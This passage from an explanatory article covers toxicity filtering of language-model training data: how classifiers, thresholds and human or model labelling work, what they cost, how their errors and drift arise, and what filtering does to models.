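# The limits of repeatedly filtering training data to remove toxicity from language models, and the alternatives

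## What is toxicity filtering, and how is it done?

Toxicity filtering removes insulting, threatening or hateful text from a language model's training data. It is one part of data curation, the wider work of choosing, labelling, removing or rewriting text before training begins. The reasoning is that a model trained on less abuse should write less of it.

A language model is a program that predicts text. During pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, developers run it over a very large corpus, mostly web pages, and adjust its parameters to make each token (a word or piece of a word) more probable given the tokens before it. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with examples, preferences or rewards. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes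 one common form, supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on curated instructions so that it follows requests and meets human expectations.

The pretraining objective does not distinguish polite sentences from abusive ones. If arguments in the corpus often end in name-calling, training raises the probability of name-calling after the opening of an argument, just as it raises the probability of "Paris" after "the capital of France is". *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested how training data affects toxicity in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When GPT-2 generated passages without a prompt, a classifier flagged at least one passage as toxic in 33% of batches of 25. Further pretraining on toxic documents raised that figure to 93%, while further pretraining the original model on non-toxic documents lowered it to 9%. Some toxicity remained, perhaps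 because GPT-2 had already memorised some of the toxic text in its original corpus.

### What counts as toxic

Most studies take their definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free scoring service run by Google's Jigsaw unit. Its *How it Works* page defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service gives each text a score from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that a reader would find the text toxic. It also scores insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity separately. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

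The definition depends on how people react, so a list of bad words can't capture it. Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser (2024), in *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, separate three forms:

- Explicit toxicity needs no interpretation: "You're an idiot, go away."
- Implicit toxicity has no insulting word in it: "You're surprisingly well-spoken for someone from that neighbourhood."
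- Context-dependent toxicity shows only beside what came before. "I couldn't agree more" is harmless alone, and toxic as a reply to a claim that women should not vote.

Detectors catch crude toxicity better than veiled toxicity. Villate-Castillo and colleagues found that Perspective API had an F1 score of 0.92 on Jigsaw's own comment collection but 0.58 on ToxiGen, a collection built around implicit toxicity. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged text that is toxic) with recall (the share of toxic text that gets flagged). A filter built on such a detector will mostly remove crude toxicity and leave much of the veiled kind in place.

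### From web crawl to training corpus

Two open projects document their filtering in enough detail to follow step by step. *Dolma* (2024) describes a three-trillion-token English corpus, and *Apertus* (2025) is the technical report for a family of open multilingual models from Switzerland.

Developers start by collecting text. The Dolma team took 25 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, kept the English pages and removed paragraphs that recur across sites, which shrank the web data from 175.1 to 27.7 terabytes. Toxicity filtering usually comes late in the process, after quality filtering and then the removal of duplicates, according to Wang and colleagues.

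Next, a program scores the text. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) points out that Perspective API's rate limits make it too slow for billions of documents. It instead uses a classifier trained on 320,000 comments from Jigsaw's public datasets and checked against Perspective's scores on 50,000 web documents. The Dolma team also trained on Jigsaw comments, but built two much lighter classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual content, and ran them on every sentence. The Apertus developers trained a separate classifier for each of nine languages, using examples labeled for five kinds of harm, such as religious bias or violence. Because toxic examples were scarce, they counted an example as toxic if it scored above zero on any of the five.

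Developers then choose a threshold and remove text that scores above it. Dolma's content filters removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text at a threshold of 0.4, and between 29.1% and 34.9% at 0.0004. The stricter threshold generally gave better results on tests of general ability, but the Dolma team chose 0.4 because the stricter one would have left the corpus short of its target size. Their filters for quality, content and duplication overlapped very little, so the losses largely added up. Instead of using a fixed score, the Apertus team removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. This makes the loss predictable, but it removes the same share from every language, regardless of how toxic that language's web pages are.

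Filtering can remove documents, sentences or single tokens, and removal need not mean deletion. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a small Hindi model, moved 498,892 of 83.6 million documents into a separate subset for later research on toxicity because they had high toxicity scores. These made up 0.6% of the documents but 1.7% of the tokens, because they were on average almost three times as long as the rest.

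### Measuring what the model writes

After training, developers test whether the filter had any effect. Gehman and colleagues built what is still the standard test. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, a quarter from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. The model takes each first half as a prompt and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API scores every continuation for toxicity.

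These scores give two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 on non-toxic prompts and 0.75 on toxic prompts. Its toxicity probability was 0.48 on non-toxic prompts and 0.88 on toxic prompts. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still reports both measures.

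A toxicity probability of 0.48 means a 48% chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, not that half of what the model writes is toxic. If every continuation had the same independent chance p of being toxic, then 1 − (1 − p)^25 = 0.48, so p would be about 2.6%. Real prompts vary widely in risk, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how much repeated sampling magnifies a rare event. Measuring toxicity this way makes sense for a product with millions of users, where rare events happen daily.

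The scorer can also be wrong. When three of the researchers judged samples by hand, they agreed with Perspective API on 88% of web documents but only 80% of GPT-2's output. If developers build a filter to imitate Perspective and then measure the result with Perspective, both the filter and the test will miss whatever Perspective misses.

### Eight strategies

A trained classifier is only one way to decide which text to remove. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviews 55 technical reports on English language models and groups their filtering methods into eight strategies.

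| Strategy | What developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on trusted collections, such as Wikipedia and books | BERT |
| Document seeding | Pick web pages by a rule of thumb, such as links that Reddit users upvoted | MPT-7B |
| Quality-based | Drop pages that look too unlike a trusted reference set | GPT-3 |
| Toxicity classifier | Drop text that a classifier scores as harmful | Qwen |
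| Rule-based | Drop text that contains words from a list | T5 |
| URL blacklist | Drop everything from listed websites | Falcon |
| Human-in-the-loop | Have people choose sites or label examples | BLOOM |
| Safety policy | Filter by the developer's own internal policy | Gemini |

Stranisci and Hardmeier list no filtering strategy for another ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, and describe a general trend away from publishing filters. Most of what outsiders know about filtering therefore comes from open projects, whose methods may differ from those of the largest companies.

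Filtering pages for quality is a poor way to remove toxicity. When the two researchers applied a quality filter modelled on GPT-3's, with popular Reddit links as the reference set, it removed 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of those that the toxicity tools had flagged. The toxicity tools themselves differ in what they flag, and a classifier called profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's hate classifier flagged. The choice of tool also affects which groups of people are filtered out of the corpus along with the abuse.

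Simple lists are still in use. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model small enough for a phone, describes filtering with a URL blacklist and a list of profane words. Lists take little compute and anyone can inspect them, but they can make a corpus look cleaner than it is. C4, the corpus used to train T5, was filtered with a word list. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) checked it with a different word list and found that 0.01% of documents were toxic. A classifier that counted any document with at least one toxic sentence put the share at 5.75%.

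### Toxic topic or toxic intent?

Word lists and simple classifiers tend to treat a page on suicide prevention like a page encouraging suicide, because the two share much of their vocabulary. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by sorting pages into Safe, Topical and Toxic. A Topical page discusses something harmful, as news reports and medical advice do, while a Toxic page promotes it. The labels cover five areas: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm. This is much broader than rudeness in a discussion, so the paper's percentages aren't directly comparable with Perspective-based ones.

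They first wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o to assign the labels, and tested it on 491 web pages that two human experts had labelled. GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages with a precision of 87%, meaning that 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. Perspective API found 51% with a precision of 80%. They then used the prompt to label 3 million pages, and trained a smaller and cheaper model, HarmFormer, on about 253,000 of them.

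In their sample of Common Crawl, 4.1% of pages were toxic, meaning they promoted harm, and 3.4% were topical, meaning they were about harmful subjects. The shares were 2.1% and 6.8% in C4, and 3.9% and 10.6% in FineWeb, a newer filtered corpus. Topical pages therefore outnumber toxic ones by roughly three to one in the filtered corpora. A filter that can't distinguish the two would remove far more reporting and advice than abuse from these corpora.

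HarmFormer reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81 for toxic pages. The labels in that test came from the GPT-4o prompt, so the figures partly measure how well HarmFormer reproduces GPT-4o's judgments. It did worst on hate and violence, with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.44. Many of its false alarms were plain news reports of hateful acts or statements, which the scheme is meant to keep. The researchers had not yet trained a language model on data filtered this way, so the benefit to the model's output is untested.

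### Why a good filter removes so much harmless text

Toxic documents are a small minority in most corpora. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API, even though OpenAI had already excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. The share was 2.1% in an open replica of the corpus.

Because toxic documents are rare, a filter can flag more harmless documents than toxic ones. Suppose 4% of a million documents are toxic, and a filter catches 90% of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 36,000 toxic documents and 48,000 harmless ones.

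| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 40,000 | 960,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 36,000 | 48,000 | 84,000 |
| Left in the corpus | 4,000 | 912,000 | 916,000 |

The filter does well at reducing the toxic share, which falls from 4% to about 0.4%, but 57% of the documents it removed were harmless. Because there are 960,000 harmless documents and only 40,000 toxic ones, a 5% false-alarm rate removes more harmless documents than a 90% success rate removes toxic ones. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 3.75% for the filter to remove more toxic documents than harmless ones.

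Running the same filter again at the same threshold changes nothing. A different filter with the same accuracy, but with errors unrelated to the first filter's, would catch 3,600 of the remaining toxic documents and discard another 45,600 harmless ones. That is almost thirteen harmless documents for each toxic one, a worse ratio than in the first pass. Real filters often learn from the same labelled comments and miss the same kinds of toxic text, so a second pass would probably catch fewer than 3,600.

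An audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) suggests that the example is plausible. The paper's classifier grades documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and the researchers treat scores of 3 or more as harmful. It flagged 4.7% of documents as harmful by that standard. When the researchers had a sample of flagged documents graded again, 85% of those that had scored 3 fell below the threshold.

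### The two objections

Villate-Castillo and colleagues make two objections to removing toxic text as a way of making chatbots civil. Continuous curation of datasets is expensive, "requiring human annotators at every stage", and removing toxic comments "may lead to the model generating unrealistic responses" because it leaves a shortage of training data. They present the second problem as a risk, not as something they observed. Both objections appear in the paper's introduction as reasons to try reinforcement learning instead. The experiments test that method on a small chatbot, BlenderBot, but don't compare it with a model trained on filtered data.

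## Why does the work have to be repeated, and what does human labelling cost?

The objection about cost is that curation is continuous and that people have to label text throughout. Both claims are true of the method in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019). The researchers wanted a classifier that would recognise offensive messages even when people tried to evade it. They paid people to try to get offensive messages past the classifier, trained a new one on the messages that got through, and then paid people to try to get past the new one.

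### Build, break, fix, repeat

The process started with a classifier based on BERT, an early Google language model, and trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers tried to write messages they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. "Offensive" meant unacceptable in a friendly chat with someone you had just met online. Workers could earn up to five points at a time, with two tries at each point.

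Once the researchers had 1,000 successful attacks, they added them to the training data and trained a new classifier. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one. After three rounds, the researchers changed the task so that workers saw part of a conversation and had to continue it offensively.

| Round | Classifiers to beat | Successful attacks collected | Workers' average score out of 5 |
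|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 1,000 | 4.56 |
| 2 | Original and round 1 | 1,000 | 2.56 |
| 3 | Original and round 2 | 1,000 | 1.60 |
| Conversation | Original and round 3 | 3,000 | 2.89 |

The repairs worked. On attacks held back for testing, the third-round classifier had an F1 score of 0.68, while a classifier trained on 3,000 offensive messages that workers had written freely, without trying to fool a classifier, scored 0.42. About 18% of the freely written messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6% of the first-round attacks and 1.2% of the third-round ones. Attackers turned instead to negation, figures of speech and insults that depend on knowing something about the world.

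But each repair worked only against the kinds of attack it had covered. The classifier trained on freely written messages scored 0.69 on first-round attacks and 0.14 on third-round ones. The change to conversations also let attackers write messages that were toxic only in context. "Reading the menu doesn't count" is harmless on its own but insulting as a reply to someone who has just said they love to read.

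The repairs also made the classifier worse at its original job. On ordinary Wikipedia comments, its recall rose from 0.82 to 0.86, but its precision fell from 0.85 to 0.71, meaning that the harmless share of the comments it flagged rose from 15% to 29%. A filter using the repaired classifier would therefore discard more harmless text.

Writing the 3,000 attacks in the first three rounds was only a small part of the human work. A classifier also needs safe examples. Dinan and colleagues used nine for every attack and had two workers review each safe example, for a total of 54,000 judgements on harmless messages.

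This is close to a worst case for anyone filtering a web crawl. Most people who post online aren't trying to get past a filter on training data, but some disguise abuse to get past the moderators of social platforms, and crawlers collect the disguised text.

### Why a finished filter goes out of date

Existing classifiers can filter new web text without new labels. The Dolma team ran the same classifiers over 25 snapshots of Common Crawl and could run them over a 26th. But a classifier becomes less reliable when the new text differs from the text it learned from.

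The most obvious reason to repeat the work is that vocabulary changes. A word list can't contain a slur coined after the list was written, and the comments used to train an older classifier include no examples of it. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a critical history of Google's scoring service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) accept that new slurs and coded language were a good reason for Google to retrain its model.

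A new language is a bigger change for a classifier. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective API scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would delete the English and keep the Hindi. This is why the Apertus developers trained a separate classifier, with its own examples, for each of nine languages.

Classifiers also fail on unfamiliar kinds of writing, even in a language they were trained on. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) set out to filter a collection of public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. An existing classifier, built for modern web text, tended to give high toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army". Word lists did no better. In one set of old newspapers, for example, "bitch" always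 meant a female animal.

Toxic comments on GitHub, where programmers discuss code, are often condescending or dismissive without containing an insult. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) gave a model with 120 billion parameters 202 conversations that people had labelled toxic, and it classified 101 of them as toxic.

Finally, the definition of toxicity can change, and old labels may not fit the new one. Perspective's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions to annotators let either condition count. Matching the public definition would require new labels, because a "toxic" label doesn't show whether the annotator thought the comment met both conditions.

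Sometimes labelling has to start again because annotators can't answer the question consistently. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. In an early trial they asked annotators for a single overall judgement, and agreement was only 0.175 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then asked two questions instead, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays them negatively, and began labelling again.

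### The measuring tool changes too

Developers who use someone else's classifier avoid most of this work, but they lose control over when the filter changes. Perspective API is the main example. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, including 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Google retrained the model without version numbers or a public log of changes, so two teams filtering the same data at the same threshold a year apart could remove different text.

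Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the difference by rescoring the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. Perspective had first scored them before September 2020. Around 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The paper gives the net fall in toxic prompts as 49%, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the paper's own counts (21,744 before, 11,676 after) give 46%. The change was larger at the top of the scale, where about 5,000 of the 25,000 full sentences that had scored 0.75 or more still did.

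Some of this fall comes from how Gehman and colleagues built the dataset. They included as many high-scoring sentences as low-scoring ones, although high scores are rare on the web. Such a sample includes many sentences that the old version happened to overrate, and almost any new version would score those lower. But scores also fell on text that nobody had selected by score, so the sampling can't explain the whole fall. For one detoxification method published only months earlier, the expected maximum toxicity of the same output fell from 0.33 to 0.24.

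Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. On the main toxicity measure, the results of 13 models changed and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. A developer who compares a newly filtered model with an older published score may therefore be measuring the effect of Google's update rather than the effect of the filter.

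Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026, and nobody will be able to repeat these checks after that. It is offering users no direct help in moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to use these scores to compare a new classifier with the old one, but not to rate new text.

The replacements for Perspective also have problems. Detoxify, the most used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's comments and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service updates its model under the same name, so the model can change without warning, as Perspective did. Every team that filtered with Perspective now has to choose a replacement, pick a new threshold and check both against human labels.

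### What the labels cost

The price of human labelling is a product of four numbers:

cost = items × labels per item × price per label × rounds

Suppose a project has five people label each of 100,000 comments, pays $0.10 per label and does this four times. The total cost is 100,000 × 5 × $0.10 × 4 = $200,000, which is more than most university groups could afford, though a company could. Labelling a billion documents once in the same way would cost $500 million. Labelling even the 83.6 million documents used for the small Hindi model in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* would cost about $42 million.

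Actual prices are of the same order of magnitude as the invented one. Besides the TikTok study, two papers on other labelling tasks report what the labelling cost or would have cost. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares people and models at labelling opinions, and *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) is about training on imperfect labels.

| Labeller | Source | Price |
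|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Hakimi and colleagues | $0.083 per comment |
| Crowdworkers | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | £0.41 per example with three labels |
| Crowdworkers | *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* | About $0.06 per label |
| ChatGPT | *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* | Under $0.003 per label |
| GPT-5.2 | Hakimi and colleagues | $0.001 per comment |
| A model on the researchers' own machines | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | At most about $0.0025 per example |
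| GPT-5.2 Pro | *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | About $0.36 per example |

The prices for human labelling are low because the texts are short. The typical comment in the set that Hakimi and colleagues had labelled was 14 words long. In the main round they paid for 18 hours of work and got 6,650 judgements, or about one every ten seconds. In total they paid $416 for 5,000 comments. Some comments had three or six annotators, so this bought 8,150 judgements at about $0.05 each.

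A web page takes much longer to judge. If reading a page takes two minutes, the same wage of £9 an hour (about $12) comes to $0.40 per judgement before fees, and the cost of the hypothetical project would rise from $200,000 to $800,000.

People therefore label a sample, and a classifier trained on it scores the rest of the corpus. The cost of human labelling then depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the corpus.

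Arnett and colleagues used a language model to label the training data for their classifier. Annotators scored only 15 passages by hand, which the researchers used to choose the model, Llama 3.1, and refine its instructions. Llama then labelled 2 million passages for five kinds of harm, and the researchers trained a small classifier called Celadon on about 640,000 of those labels. They write that they could not afford to have people verify all of Llama's labels. Checking each passage once at $0.10 would have cost $200,000.

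Developers use the small classifier because it is faster. On one Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models, Llama took 205 minutes to label 100,000 texts and Celadon took 5. At those speeds, a billion texts would need about 34,000 chip-hours with Llama and 830 with Celadon. If an hour costs $3, developers would spend roughly $100,000 with Llama or $2,500 with Celadon each time they change the filter and score the corpus again, both far less than $500 million.

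A new filter does not change a model that has already learned from the old corpus. A thorough fix requires pretraining the model again on the newly filtered corpus. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, and running a model over text takes about two. Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 210 times as much computation as scoring the same text with a 100-million-parameter classifier, so it usually makes more sense to save an improved filter for the next model than to retrain the current one.

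So repeated curation is expensive, but human labelling is not the main cost, because people read only samples of the corpus, and these can be small. Deciding how much to trust their labels is a harder problem.

### When annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree when labelling toxic text. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a set of social media posts that annotators labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of its 15,383 training posts. Some disagreements don't matter for filtering. For 405 of 950 disputed posts in the test set, every annotator chose either "hate speech" or "offensive". They disagreed only about how bad the post was, so a filter that removes both kinds would remove it whichever label was right.

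Disagreements over whether a post is toxic at all matter more, and they are linked to raters' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) report two US studies. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their views. The posts included racist remarks about Black people, harmless posts in African American English and harmless posts with swearing. In the second, which was closer to ordinary labelling, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each one.

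In the first study, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the racist posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). More conservative annotators rated African American English as more toxic, and annotators with traditional views rated swearing as more toxic. The link between racist beliefs and lower ratings was also present in the second study, but weaker. Sap and colleagues also found that Perspective's scores for racist posts were closer to the ratings of people high on the racism scale than to those of people low on it.

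The choice of annotators therefore helps define what counts as toxic, even when nobody intends it to. Two teams could give the same instructions to different groups of annotators and end up with filters that remove different text.

More labels per item help with only some disagreements. *ToxiREX* (2026) sorts the disagreements in its own annotations by cause. Some are annotator mistakes, some are cases where both answers are correct, some follow from an earlier disagreement about the same comment, and the rest fit none of these categories. Extra labels will outvote a careless mistake. Where people really differ, extra labels only measure the split more precisely, which is expensive.

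If 60% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic, a majority vote among five random annotators will label it toxic 68% of the time, so about a third of such comments get the minority's label by chance. With 25 annotators, the vote returns "toxic" 85% of the time, but the labelling costs five times as much.

Majority votes do have some value. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert label 120 of their comments without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them, and agreed with individual workers more often than the workers agreed with each other. Agreement varied widely by subject, with pairs of annotators agreeing on over 90% of comments on clear-cut topics but only 56–69% on the most contested ones.

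Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, object that a majority vote hides harm that only a minority recognises. They wrote 250 test sentences, most of them containing veiled abuse such as blackmail, stereotyping and sexual harassment. Perspective scored an F1 of 0.08 on them, and GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, scored 0.61 after seeing a few examples.

The gap exaggerates Perspective's weakness, because the researchers had kept many of the sentences for their low Perspective scores and had supplied the "human" ratings themselves. On 1,000 tweets from an existing hate speech test, the two systems were almost level, at 0.48 and 0.52. The test gives no evidence that majority voting is why Perspective misses veiled abuse.

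### The people who read the text

Labelling can also harm the annotators, which the formula leaves out. In January 2023, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, employed by the contractor Sama, to label text that included descriptions of sexual abuse, torture and suicide. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. All four workers *TIME* interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. OpenAI confirmed that the labels had helped it build a toxicity detector and remove toxic text from training data.

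Later researchers treat the risk as established and try to reduce it. Hakimi and colleagues warned their annotators about the content, let them stop at any time and paid them £9 an hour however fast they worked. One reason the researchers give for using models is to spare people exposure to such content. Arnett and colleagues give the same reason for having Llama do most of their labelling, and accept slightly less accurate labels.

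Efforts to save money can increase annotators' exposure to toxic text. If 4% of web pages are toxic, a team has to label 25,000 random pages to find 1,000 toxic ones. Having a classifier pick out likely candidates first is cheaper, but each annotator then reads far more abuse per hour. Hakimi and colleagues built their sample so that 40% of it was text a model had marked as hostile. At that proportion, the invented project's 2 million labels would require up to 800,000 readings of toxic text.

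### Can models do the labelling?

Labelling with a model is much cheaper than human labelling, unless the developer picks the most expensive model. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 immigration-related TikTok comments for $28, plus about $6 for another model to select them. GPT-5.2 Pro costs $0.36 per example, about as much as a panel of three crowdworkers.

The labels' accuracy is harder to judge. Hakimi and colleagues used four base models to train small classifiers on labels from people and from models, then tested them all on comments that several people had labelled. Classifiers trained on 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels beat those trained on 3,800 human labels for three of the four base models. In the best case, the GPT-5.2 labels cost $28 and gave an average F1 score across the two classes of 0.77, compared with $316 and 0.73 for the human labels. When GPT-5.2 labelled the same 3,800 comments as the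 people, its labels were about as good as theirs or slightly better.

That comparison favours the models a little because each of the 3,800 training comments had only one human label, the cheapest kind of human labelling, rather than a majority vote. The result also depended on how the researchers put the question. GPT-5.2 marked 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile when asked for a single overall judgement, but 34% when asked the same two questions as the human labellers.

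Average scores can improve while consistent errors remain. Every version that Hakimi and colleagues tried marked far too many comments about border control as hostile, and GPT-5.2 with the two questions did so at a rate 49 percentage points above the human rate. A filter built on those labels would remove political argument about border control as well as abuse.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven language models with crowd labels on news comments. The models tended to mistake the word "you" for an attack. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, which labelled all 1.25 million comments, called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those with no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same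 two groups.

Haiku was also too strict overall, flagging 22% of all comments while the crowd's majority flagged 7.6%. A developer could fix that by raising the threshold, but all seven models still preferred text without "you" even when they flagged as many comments as the crowd did. Showing Haiku the comment being answered increased the distortion.

This error is worse for filtering than random noise. People say "you" when they talk to each other, so a filter trained on these labels would remove conversation more readily than encyclopedia articles. The usual check, overall agreement with the crowd's labels, would not reveal the problem. When Yue and Vance set all seven models to flag as many comments as the crowd did, the two models that agreed best with the crowd overall also made the errors that most distorted the relation between toxicity and depth in a thread.

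A classifier trained on a model's labels also learns the model's mistakes. Llama, for example, was very sensitive to any description of violence, which matters in a collection full of old newspapers. Arnett and colleagues tested Celadon on 133,000 passages that Llama had labelled, and its accuracy was 70–75% when every level of severity counted equally. As with HarmFormer and GPT-4o, that figure measures how closely the small model's labels match the large model's. The evidence that Llama's labels were right comes from 15 passages that people had scored.

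Curation therefore doesn't need "human annotators at every stage", because models can produce nearly all the training labels for a fraction of the price. But developers still need a test set labelled by people to check whether the models' labels are right. It must be large enough to reveal errors on particular topics and styles, and developers need a new one whenever the language or the definition of toxicity changes.

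### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

A compromise is to let models handle the clear cases and pay people to review the rest. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, who raised the objection about annotators at every stage, have worked on this approach. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) trains a classifier to predict how much annotators would disagree about a comment, and uses the prediction to guide human review.

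A larger model can do the second check. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe CuratorKIT, a free software library for preparing post-training data. By default, its toxicity filter accepts text that Detoxify scores below 0.1 and rejects text above 0.5. It can send text in between to a language model, so developers pay for that model only when the cheap classifier's score is inconclusive.

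Rahman and colleagues sent the doubtful cases to people. A small language model read each GitHub conversation once, labelled it as toxic or not, and rated it from 0 to 10 on eight features, such as escalation and subtle criticism. A second program used those ratings to predict which labels were probably wrong. On 898 conversations that people had already labelled, the second program picked out 80 for review and caught 69% of the model's errors. Based on the reported figures, review reduced the number of errors from about 78 to about 24.

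Simpler ways of finding the errors failed. When the researchers picked out labels that the model was unsure about, they caught 14% of its errors. When they picked out conversations on which a second language model disagreed, they caught 5%, less than a random selection of the same size would have.

Self-reported confidence may become even less useful as models do more of the labelling. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on human labels reported more than 90% confidence in 2% to 14% of their errors, compared with 11% to 30% for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels. If only low-confidence cases were sent to people, they would never see those errors.

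Rahman and colleagues then applied their method to more than 124,000 conversations, and people had to review only about 1.5% of them. The test set had been 22% toxic, much more than ordinary GitHub discussions, so the 69% may not hold there. Open hostility towards a person hardly affected which conversations the program selected for review, because the language model usually classified those correctly. Annotators were therefore spared much of the plainest abuse and mostly reviewed tense and ambiguous exchanges.

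The saving is similar for the preference judgements used in post-training. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) matched the quality of full human annotation with 6–7% of the human labels.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) treats the decision to send a content moderation case to a human reviewer as a balance between the cost of errors and the cost of review. In the simplest version, where the reviewer is always right, a case is worth sending if the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of the review. For example, if a review costs $0.10 and a wrong decision costs $2, moderators should send every case with more than a 5% chance of error.

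Under the same rule, however, hardly any single page in a pretraining corpus is worth ten cents of a person's time, because one wrongly kept page among a billion does almost no harm. Reviewing even 1.5% of a billion documents would cost $1.5 million for one label on each of 15 million documents. A label does far more good in the classifier's training or test data, where it can affect the decision on every document in the corpus.

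## What does a model gain and lose when toxic text is removed?

Filtering makes models less toxic. In two studies, removing around 40% of a web corpus roughly halved the chance that a model would continue a harmless prompt with something toxic. But the filtered models answered questions slightly less well, recognised toxicity less reliably and were worse at predicting the language of some minority groups. These losses grow as the filter gets stricter, and some come from the filter's mistakes.

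### The first experiments

Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic text. In 2021, two teams instead trained models from scratch on filtered text, though those models are tiny by today's standards.

*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that needs no labelled comments. The researchers wrote short "trigger phrases" that summed up views they wanted to remove, such as "Social justice warriors hate the white race." A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on unfiltered text, calculated p(t | d), the probability that trigger phrase t would come straight after the opening of document d. For the phrase above, this probability is higher if d is a white supremacist essay than if it is a cake recipe. If any phrase scored above a threshold, the researchers removed the document.

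This saves some of the repeated work, since a new kind of abuse requires a new phrase rather than thousands of new labels. But it requires a capable model, and models with 128 million and 355 million parameters did not reliably find the right text. Even with the large model, phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia.

Eleven of the researchers' colleagues checked a sample by hand.

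| | Harmful | Reporting or counter-speech | Harmless | Unreadable or not English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked for removal | 9.4% | 5.9% | 83.2% | 1.6% |
| Marked to keep | 0.7% | 0.8% | 92.7% | 5.9% |

Harmful documents were 14 times as common among those the filter marked for removal as among those it kept, so it was finding the right kind of text. But five of every six documents it marked were harmless, because harmful ones are rare. For every ten harmful documents it marked, it also marked six that reported on hateful views or argued against them. The final threshold removed 3.7% of the text. If the proportions in the table held at that threshold, about two thirds of the harmful documents stayed in.

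The researchers then trained models with 355 million parameters on different versions of the data and used Perspective API to score 5,000 continuations from each. Models trained on the likelihood-filtered text had lower maximum toxicity than models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered with a word list alone. But the model trained on unfiltered text did best on two standard tests of language prediction.

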